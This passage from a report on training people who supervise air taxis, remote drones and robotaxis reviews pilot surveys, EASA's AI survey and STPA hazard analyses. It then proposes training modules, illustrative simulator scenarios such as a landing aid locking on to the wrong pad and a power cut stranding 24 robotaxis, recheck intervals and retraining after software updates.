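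Training for this job should therefore include realistic radio traffic. A supervisor who practises with three aircraft but little radio traffic may be unprepared when three controllers call during an emergency. Trainees should also practise handing their other aircraft to a colleague as soon as one aircraft needs their full attention. *Operator Workload and Task Allocation in m:N Operational Architectures*, a NASA study, examined how ten experienced drone operators preferred to divide tasks in a simulated delivery service, and how workload, trust and self-confidence might affect those preferences.

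BriefGlance reports Wisk's argument that ground supervision removes the danger of relying on a single pilot. This helps if the supervisor falls ill and a colleague is free to take over, but an overloaded supervisor can affect three aircraft instead of one. Failures that trigger no alert are another concern, especially under the remote oversight in EASA's draft Level 3 guidance, where a person intervenes only after an alert. A good simulator test would simulate an emergency on one aircraft while another drifts towards the wrong landing site without triggering an alert.

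### Surveys and expert studies

#### A pilot who falls ill

In *Pilots' Perspectives on Urban Air Mobility Safety Challenges and Potential Solutions*, Ghatas, Samani and colleagues describe NASA interviews with nine helicopter pilots and three pilots of small aeroplanes. The pilots imagined flying an air taxi near Dallas with about 50 others in the air. They answered roughly 20 questions on each of 11 scenarios, but the paper reports only one of the scenarios. In that scenario, a lone pilot becomes dizzy and cannot communicate properly while the aircraft loses speed and height. The aircraft cannot land itself, and nobody on the ground can fly it.

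The pilots agreed that existing procedures do not deal well with this emergency. Most said they would call for help on the frequency they were already using if they could speak. That call would probably reach their company's dispatcher or nearby pilots. But they thought air traffic control was the best place to call, because controllers can keep other aircraft away and send emergency services.

A sick pilot may be unable to change radio frequency, so the dispatcher needs training too. A drill could begin with a slurred or unfinished message and measure how long the dispatcher takes to alert air traffic control. The pilots also discussed automatic landing, help from passengers and remote control. After a short safety briefing, a passenger might be able to press an emergency-landing button but could hardly land the aircraft by hand.

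#### The difficulties of city flying

*Pilot Training Challenges for Advanced Air Mobility*, by Kontos and Lehmann, reports on a focus group of experts that finished in April 2022. Five experts took part in a preliminary study, but the paper doesn't report how many took part in the main study. It highlights the challenges of crowded airspace, busy radio channels, and emergencies near buildings where the wind is hard to predict. Kontos and Lehmann recommend simulators with realistic traffic and local weather, because these emergencies are too dangerous to practise in a real aircraft.

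The paper also argues that simpler controls may require more training, to prepare pilots for the automation. This agrees with Bainbridge's argument, but the focus group did not test this claim. The paper also repeats a consultancy's forecast of close to 60,000 air-taxi pilots by 2028, which now looks far too optimistic. Pilots and instructors know a lot about wind and radio traffic from helicopters, so their views on those subjects deserve more weight than forecasts about a new industry.

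#### A list of risks without a ranking

Kopyt and Stephens (2026), in *Risk Identification and Mitigations in Advanced Air Mobility Operations*, aimed to identify the most critical risks. They reviewed earlier studies and produced tables with 45 entries, including lost data links, icing, passenger illness and "unexpected automation behavior", but did not score the entries by likelihood or severity. A trainer could use the tables to check for missing scenarios, but not to decide which ones to practise most often.

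The review discusses one response to a common-cause event, the ability to ground all drones quickly during a system-wide emergency. For air taxis, this would create a new problem because every aircraft would need somewhere to land. Kopyt and Stephens also consider it unknown how moving from one aircraft per pilot to several would affect safety. The second half of their paper simulates 73,167 aircraft over Warsaw but examines their routes and altitudes rather than the people supervising them.

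#### Losing skills to automation

The largest of these surveys comes from EASA. Berlenga (2025), in *Ethics for AI in Aviation*, analysed answers from 231 aviation professionals who worked with AI or whose work it affected. They rated eight imagined uses of AI for comfort, trust and acceptance on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 4.4, slightly above the midpoint of 4. EASA (2025) described this as cautious optimism, while Berlenga concluded that there was a long way to go. Berlenga's reading seems fairer, since 171 of the 231 respondents rejected at least one use.

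The lowest-rated case, at 3.62, concerned de-skilling. Respondents imagined being an air traffic controller who supervises an AI system that keeps aircraft apart. The system needs human help about once a year, and the controller trains in a simulator every three months. A cyberattack then disables the system during heavy traffic. Of the 204 respondents who answered the comfort question, 53% felt uncomfortable with their skills for taking over and 32% felt comfortable.

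Many respondents lacked confidence even with training every three months, which should worry companies that plan to rely on one check a year. Those who rejected the scenario most often asked for regular manual practice, and others wanted recurrent training or practice with critical failures. But the survey measured how people expected to feel, not how well they would perform. It was also open to anyone who met its conditions, so people with strong views about AI may have been more likely to answer.

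Respondents were also wary of AI that monitors a pilot's body to estimate workload, rating their trust in it at only 3.86. Attention monitoring could help prevent another crash like Uber's, so when a company introduces its training, it should explain who will see the data and whether managers can use it for discipline. More respondents held the organisation that deploys an AI system responsible for it (34%) than the person using it (13%), so pilots may resist EASA's view that the end user always remains responsible.

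### How the experts' hazards compare with the other evidence

None of these studies provides a true ranking of hazards for air-taxi operators, but their emphasis differs noticeably from that of the investigations, experiments and service records.

| Hazard | Surveys and expert studies | Investigations, experiments and service records |
|---|---|---|
| City wind, obstacles and crowded airspace | Prominent in the 2022 focus group | Little direct evidence, because few air taxis are in service |
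| A lone pilot falls ill | The one scenario reported from NASA's interviews | Not a cause in the four accident cases |
| Loss of skill | Lowest-rated case in EASA's survey | Diagnosis may suffer more than hand-flying |
| A silent automation error | One kind of entry in a long list of risks | Central to the 737 MAX and Tempe crashes |
| Misunderstanding a warning | Little discussed | Central to Air France 447 |
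| Many vehicles needing help at once | Discussed mainly as a future traffic problem | Overwhelmed Waymo's remote staff in San Francisco |

The experts mostly named hazards in the aircraft or its surroundings. A risk table lists a sensor failure as a single entry, but people's response to the failure can turn it into a disaster, as on Air France 447. Surveys may also underestimate inattention, because few people expect that they will look down at a phone while driving.

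Surveys can still reveal hazards that accident records miss. There have been too few air-taxi flights to show how often pilots fall ill or misjudge the wind beside a tower, and course designers shouldn't wait for crashes to find out. Helicopter pilots' experience is a reasonable starting point, as long as companies revise the training scenarios once air-taxi pilots have flown real routes.

The two results on de-skilling both support practising the decisions that automation normally makes. The 747 experiment suggested that pilots need practice at diagnosis more than at hand-flying. EASA's respondents asked for manual practice, but the manual job in their scenario was controlling air traffic, which is mostly mental work.

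Companies could make expert opinion more useful by collecting it straight after a simulator session. They could ask the operator what went wrong, when the first sign appeared and how well the response worked, and compare the answers with the recording. For example, the comparison could show that an operator who felt fully in control noticed the first warning 40 seconds late, a training need that an ordinary survey would miss.

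## A training programme built from this evidence

Accident records and surveys contain only hazards that somebody has met or thought of. A hazard analysis is a more systematic way to find the others, because analysts go through everything the vehicle and its operator can do and work out how each action could become dangerous.

### Deriving scenarios from a hazard analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson proposed, suits this job well. It treats an accident as a failure of control, so it can find dangers that arise when every component works as designed. It has four steps:

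1. List the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and what information comes back.
3. For each command, ask whether it could be unsafe if it is missing, wrong, badly timed, or too short or long.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe action.

*Integrating Vision Systems and STPA for Robust Landing and Take-Off* (Banik, Kim and colleagues, 2024) applies these steps to an uncrewed aircraft whose camera reads a printed marker on the landing pad. It identifies four ways the resulting pad position could be unsafe. One of the causes is a neighbouring marker of a different size, which can produce the wrong position and would make a good exercise.

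Banik and colleagues' analysis leads to engineering fixes, so a trainer has to add the cue the operator would get, the time available and a safe response. In the table below, the first two columns follow their analysis. The other three are illustrations for a piloted air taxi that descends from 60 metres at 1.5 metres a second and so lands after 40 seconds.

| Unsafe action of the landing aid | Possible cause | Cue for the pilot | Time available | Safe response |
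|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives no pad position | Covered marker or poor light | No guidance on the display | Up to 40 seconds | Climb away and use another aid |
| Gives a position when the right marker is out of sight | Neighbouring marker | Map and painted pad number disagree with the guidance | 27 seconds, if the pilot must decide by 20 metres | Disconnect the aid and climb away |
| Gives positions in the wrong order | Slow image processing | Guidance jumps back and forth | A few seconds | Disconnect the aid and steady the aircraft |
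| Stops giving a position during landing | Wrong altitude reading or covered marker | Guidance disappears near the pad | 10 seconds from 15 metres | Land by eye if the pad is clear; otherwise climb |

A row should become a training scenario only if the operator gets a usable cue and has time to act on it. That time must cover noticing the cue, deciding, acting and the vehicle's response. Airline pilots took 4.1 seconds on average just to make their first control input in an unexpected stall, so a company shouldn't rely on a pilot to handle a failure that leaves only three seconds to respond. The third row is doubtful as a training scenario for this reason, and better image processing would be a safer solution than training.

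A full analysis produces far more scenarios than a course can cover. In *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA*, Elizebeth, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified 317 unsafe actions in piloted air-taxi flights between London and Silverstone, and gave 110 of them high priority. They ranked each action by the severity of the loss, the position of the person or organisation responsible, and expert scores for five factors, including likelihood and ease of detection. A trainer could use the same scores and, as evidence-based training does, add one for how much practice would help.

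The study assumed an aircraft with no autonomous flight and didn't analyse its design, so its method could not reveal a faulty landing aid. It was better at finding failures between organisations, such as a controller who clears an air taxi without knowing that another aircraft has left its planned route. A company would need to analyse both the aircraft's design and the coordination between organisations.

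*Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Teleoperated Road Vehicles* (Hoffmann and Diermeyer, 2021) lists 27 possible causes of one unsafe action in remote driving, failing to brake for an object in the lane. Eighteen of the causes concern what the operator can see, including dirt on the lens, a lost connection and a faulty screen, while three concern missing or wrong training. These counts are a good reason to check the equipment before giving an operator more training, although they don't show how often each cause occurs.

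Companies can also compare their scenarios with existing lists. Kettwich, Schrank and colleagues (2021) developed a system for classifying more than 150 remote-operation scenarios by vehicle, workstation, environment and the other people involved. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) proposes a formal structure for writing scenarios, partly so that reviewers can spot gaps.

### Modules for each role

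The seven modules below apply to every role, but the exercises differ.

| Module | On-board pilot | Remote pilot | Safety driver | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System limits | Predict when fog will defeat the landing aid | Predict which route will use too much battery | Predict what the car will do at roadworks | Identify streets with a weak signal | Predict the car's next move before approving it |
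| Silent failures | Catch a believable but wrong altitude | Catch one aircraft drifting while another needs help | Catch smooth steering towards a barrier | Catch a frozen picture | Catch a crash that the car reports as a blocked lane |
| Takeover or safe stop | Fly by hand when automatic slowing fails | Choose a landing site after a motor fails | Brake or steer without warning | Stop when the car doesn't match the command | Keep a car stopped when the picture is unclear |
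| Lost link | Continue without help from the ground | Set a safe plan before the signal fades | Finish the trip by hand | Stop when delay rises | Refuse to advise on an old picture |
| Common-cause events and triage | Land before sites fill up | Rank aircraft by urgency | Report the pattern and take over | Move the car that blocks the others | Sort the queue and alert the manager |
| Passengers and first responders | Land with a sick passenger | Calm the cabin during a diversion | Secure the car, then help | Move the car as police direct | Explain to a firefighter how to move the car |
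| Escalation and reporting | Describe a fault clearly to engineers | Hand other aircraft to a colleague | Record precautionary takeovers | Report an injury in plain words | Pass on a mislabelled request |

The next table gives two grades for each skill, one for the evidence that operators need it and one for the evidence that training improves it. No module has a "strong" grade for training, which would require several controlled trials in the job being trained for, with a follow-up months later. "Moderate" means at least one controlled trial found a large benefit, but in a small group or a different job.

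| Module | Main evidence | Need for the skill | Benefit of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| System limits | Test-track crashes; experiments with explanations of a car's decisions | Strong | Weak |
| Silent failures | 737 MAX investigations; spacecraft-simulator experiment | Strong | Moderate |
| Takeover or safe stop | Air France 447; simulator trials with airline pilots | Strong | Moderate for pilots, weak for drivers |
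| Lost link | Hazard analyses; NASA's drone course | Moderate | Weak |
| Common-cause events and triage | Service records from the San Francisco power cut | Moderate | Untested |
| Passengers and first responders | Service records; interviews with pilots | Moderate | Untested |
| Escalation and reporting | Cruise and Lion Air investigations | Moderate | Untested |

The untested modules still belong in the course because the exercises cost little to run and the failures they cover have already happened. Until someone tests whether these modules work, companies should spend less time on them than on silent failures and takeovers.

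#### Learning to drive remotely

*Learning from Disengagements* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) provides some evidence on how much supervised practice a remote driver needs. The study followed 25 remote drivers at Vay, a German company, who drove cars around Las Vegas with a safety driver on board. Over about 14,300 km, the safety drivers stepped in 183 times because of a remote driver's mistake. The rate of these interventions fell sharply over each driver's first 400 km, or roughly 20 hours at their average speeds, and then levelled off.

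Only 16 of the 25 drivers contributed data beyond 500 km, so part of the fall could reflect weaker drivers leaving. The study had no control group, and Hans works for Vay. Still, 400 km with a safety driver seems a reasonable starting point for similar streets. That training would not prepare anyone for emergencies, since the drivers worked in dry daylight and the analysis excluded technical failures.

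The lost-link module could also take some content from Vay's course. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) describes separate training on the equipment and on the local area, including places where the network may be weak. *Evaluation of Remote Driver Performance in Urban Environment Operational Design Domains* (2025) reports that trainees get used to the car's automatic safe stop.

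#### Passengers who don't answer

An exercise on unresponsive passengers would be a common-sense addition to the passenger module. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes a man in Los Angeles who fell asleep on the way home from a party and woke to firefighters opening the door. Calling an ambulance for every sleeping passenger wastes the crews' time, but an assistant who assumes that a silent passenger is asleep may miss a stroke. The exercise could use the same camera image for a sleeping passenger and one having a stroke, and let the trainee find out more by speaking, raising the volume and looking for breathing. If the passenger still doesn't respond, the trainee should call for help.

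### Illustration: a landing aid chooses the wrong pad

The distances, times and procedures in this session are invented, but the technology is realistic. EASA includes a visual landing guidance system among the worked examples in its 2024 concept paper.

The scenario starts with a pilot flying alone towards a rooftop with two pads, whose centres are 25 metres apart. The vertiport has assigned Pad 1, but a trolley covers its marker. The landing aid locks on to Pad 2, where a worker is moving a charging cable. A separate monitor compares the aid's position with the one from satellite navigation and raises an alarm only if they differ by more than 30 metres. The battery has enough charge for another approach or a diversion. Company procedure forbids changing pads below 20 metres.

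The pilot has booked a session on gusty wind. The aid works normally on the first two approaches and fails on the third.

| Time after the aid locks on | Height | Cue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 60 m | The display shows a normal lock, and the guidance shifts left |
| 5 seconds | About 52 m | The map shows the aircraft moving away from Pad 1 |
| 10 seconds | 45 m | The pilot can read a painted "2" on the pad ahead |
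| 20 seconds | 30 m | The worker is clearly visible |
| 27 seconds | 20 m | Last point for stopping the approach |
| 40 seconds | 0 m | The aircraft lands on Pad 2 if the pilot does nothing |

**Correct actions.** The pilot should:

1. Disconnect the aid and climb away, before trying to work out what went wrong.
2. Compare the map, the pad number and the assignment.
3. Tell the vertiport what happened and check the battery.
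4. Land on Pad 1 without the aid once it is clear, or divert.
5. Report the fault, including the trolley and the first cue.

**Common errors.** The pilot may accept the normal display and stop looking outside. A pilot who notices the problem may restart the aid, which will probably lock on to the same marker, or keep descending while trying to diagnose the fault. The pilot may also be tempted to slide across to Pad 1 at the last moment to save battery charge. NASA's test pilots slowed down late for a similar reason.

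To pass, the pilot must begin to climb before 20 metres without a prompt, leave the aid off at that site, and land with the required battery reserve. Afterwards, the pilot must name a source that disagreed with the aid, so that the assessor can identify anyone who climbed away because of the wind and never noticed the wrong pad. The 20-metre limit is a judgement, and a company should set its own from the aircraft's climb performance and the obstacles around the site.

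In some runs, the vertiport should reassign the pilot to Pad 2 by radio, so that the aid is now right. A pilot who climbs away every time has learned to distrust the aid instead of checking it. Other runs could use a different cause from the hazard analysis, such as a wrong altitude reading that switches the aid off at 15 metres.

### Illustration: a power cut stops 24 robotaxis

This session is also invented, but its main problems come from San Francisco. The trainee, a remote assistant, starts a seemingly ordinary exercise on blocked lanes, using recorded cases at a normal workstation. Colleagues are busy, so the trainee has to handle every request from one district. A shift manager also takes part, because remote assistants can't suspend trips.

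| Minute | Event | Correct action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Two cars ask whether they can cross junctions with dark signals | Check a fresh picture of each junction and answer |
| 2 | Five more requests arrive from nearby streets | Tell the manager they seem to share a cause, and ask for new trips in the area to stop |
| 4 | 24 cars are waiting | Stop taking requests in order and sort them by danger |
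| 5 | A dispatcher reports a car blocking an ambulance but gives the wrong street | Answer within 30 seconds, find the car by its number plate and deal with it first |
| 8 | The picture from a car outside a fire station freezes | Give the car no advice; explain to the crew how to move it, and send field staff |
| 10 | The power company promises electricity within an hour | The manager keeps new trips suspended until the signals work |
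| 12 | A car on tram tracks is stuck behind another robotaxi | Move the front car, then the one on the tracks |

At five seconds per request, sorting the requests from 24 cars takes two minutes. If each car then takes three minutes to handle, the three urgent cars and the one blocking the tracks take another 12. A trainee who starts sorting at minute 4 should finish those four cars at about minute 18. A trainee who works in order of arrival would not reach the 22nd car until more than an hour after starting.

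Trainees' most likely mistake is to treat each request as a separate, reasonable question and keep answering. They may also choose the easiest cars to shorten the queue faster, approve a crossing from an old picture, or promise a fire crew that a car will move without checking that it can. The manager's most likely mistake is to believe what the power company says.

To pass, the assistant must report the common cause by minute 4, free the ambulance's path within four minutes of the call, and deal with every urgent car by minute 20. An assistant who relies on a frozen picture to send a car forward fails automatically. The 30-second limit for answering the phone comes from California's rules, but the other limits are judgements. In the closest experiment, by Colley and colleagues, participants received at most four requests at once, so it can't show how well people cope with 24.

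Later versions should change the cause. A mobile network failure would leave the assistant with poor pictures everywhere. Crowds leaving a stadium would produce a burst of requests that need no suspension.

### Assessment and rechecks

Examiners should grade what the operator does and says, using behaviours they can see on a recording. For silent failures, these might include checking a second source, stating what the vehicle should do next, and taking a safe first action before diagnosing the fault. The examiner should not be the trainee's instructor. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), which covers remotely operated ships, also recommends that operators provide evidence of their competence beyond completing a course.

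The operator may know that a check is due but should not know what will fail, when, or whether anything will. Some runs should contain no failure. Examiners should count unnecessary interventions as well as missed errors, because an operator who stopped every car would miss no errors but would block traffic.

One test shows very little about reliability. An operator who misses one silent failure in five has an 80% chance of passing a single test, but only about a 7% chance of catching 12 in a row. The monthly hidden cases suggested earlier for remote assistants would therefore give a much better measure within a year. Trainers can't introduce hidden failures on real flights, so pilots need several short, varied problems at each check.

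No study sets the right interval between checks for any of these roles. The following intervals are judgements:

| Check | Proposed interval | Nearest support |
|---|---|---|
| Silent failures and diagnosis | 3 months | Pilots lost diagnostic skills after four months without flying |
| Emergency flying or takeover | 6 months | US instrument checks |
| Triage and lost link | 3 months | NASA's 90-day cycle for its drone pilots |
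| Emergency telephone line | One unannounced call a month to each shift | None |
| All modules | 12 months | US competency checks |

Companies should adjust these intervals using their own results. For example, if more than one operator in ten fails a recheck, the company could halve the interval for that module. The one-in-ten threshold is also a judgement, and a small company would need to combine several rounds of results before relying on it.

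### Retraining after a software update

A software update can leave a well-trained operator with wrong expectations of the vehicle. Hoffmann and Diermeyer list a change in the vehicle as one cause of an incorrect mental model. For example, a safety driver who knows that the old software brakes late for cyclists may wait too long to intervene when the new version doesn't brake at all.

The California DMV's testing rules require safety drivers to know the limitations of the vehicle's technology. A driver who knows only the old limitations would probably not meet that requirement.

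Before releasing an update, the company should run its library of training scenarios on the old and new software and compare the results. Engineers usually look for scenarios in which the car now does worse. Trainers should also look for changes in the warning, the time available or the correct response, even if the car does better overall. The amount of retraining can then depend on what changed:

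| Effect of the update | Example | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No change in how the system fails or what the operator does | Smoother braking at ordinary stops | Written notice |
| A known failure now occurs in different conditions | The car misreads lane closures only at night | Recorded examples and a short test before the next shift |
| A new failure, a lost warning or less time to respond | The landing aid no longer warns of a covered marker | Simulator session and unannounced check before supervising the new version |

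These categories are based on judgement, since no study has compared ways of retraining operators after an update. Frequent simulator sessions would be expensive. Companies could reduce the cost by grouping changes that affect operators into fewer releases, except for urgent safety fixes.

During a gradual release, an assistant may get a request from a car with the old software and then one from a car with the new version. The screen should show which version the car has, but a version number is easy to overlook in a busy queue. It would be safer to update the cars one district at a time and assign only retrained staff to each updated district.

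The list of known problems can change within weeks. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* reports that the recall over closed construction lanes was Waymo's second in two months, after one over flooded roads. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that as the company expands, its cars keep encountering situations they are not prepared for. Trainers should therefore add new scenarios every month, drawn from service records and from each new city.

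### Hazards that training should not cover

For some hazards, the operator has no useful cue, too little time or too much work. A company should address these through design or staffing rather than training.

| Hazard | Why training is not enough | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden loss of control in a low hover | The aircraft may hit the ground before the pilot can respond | Backup motors, sensors and flight computers |
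| A pedestrian in front of a car that fails to brake | A distracted safety driver may look up too late | Independent automatic braking; attention monitoring |
| A car that moves after hitting someone | Remote staff see the scene too late | Keep the car stopped until someone checks underneath |
| Silent errors in cars nobody is watching | The assistant gets no cue | An independent monitor that fails in different ways |
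| Hours of uneventful supervision | Attention fades even in motivated people | Shorter turns, breaks and a second person during tests |
| Complete loss of the data link | The operator can no longer send commands | An automatic safe stop or landing |
| More urgent requests than staff can answer | Faster work barely shortens the queue | Fewer requests, reserve staff and automatic limits on new trips |
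| A lone pilot who collapses | The trained person can't act | Automatic landing that a passenger or ground staff can start |

Lost links are the clearest example. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) argues that a sufficiently reliable connection is almost impossible to guarantee. It proposes allowing remote driving only where the vehicle can reach a safe stop using a system dedicated to that purpose. Training can still teach remote drivers to slow down before a weak-signal area, but the car must be able to stop without them.

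*Automated vehicles* (2026) notes that the roadside may not have acceptable space for several vehicles from one fleet to stop. Companies should choose parking places for a citywide emergency in advance, since an assistant with 24 cars waiting has no time to look for space.

In many of the incidents in *When Stopping Fails* (2026), first responders had to contact remote staff or disable the car by hand. Better training would shorten those calls, but field staff who can reach a stranded car quickly would spare fire crews more work. California DMV's *Express Terms*, a draft of the 2026 rules, included a provision for companies to describe the response time, number and location of the people who would support a stopped car. A regulator could check that description by calling a power-cut drill on a Friday evening and counting how many of those people arrive.
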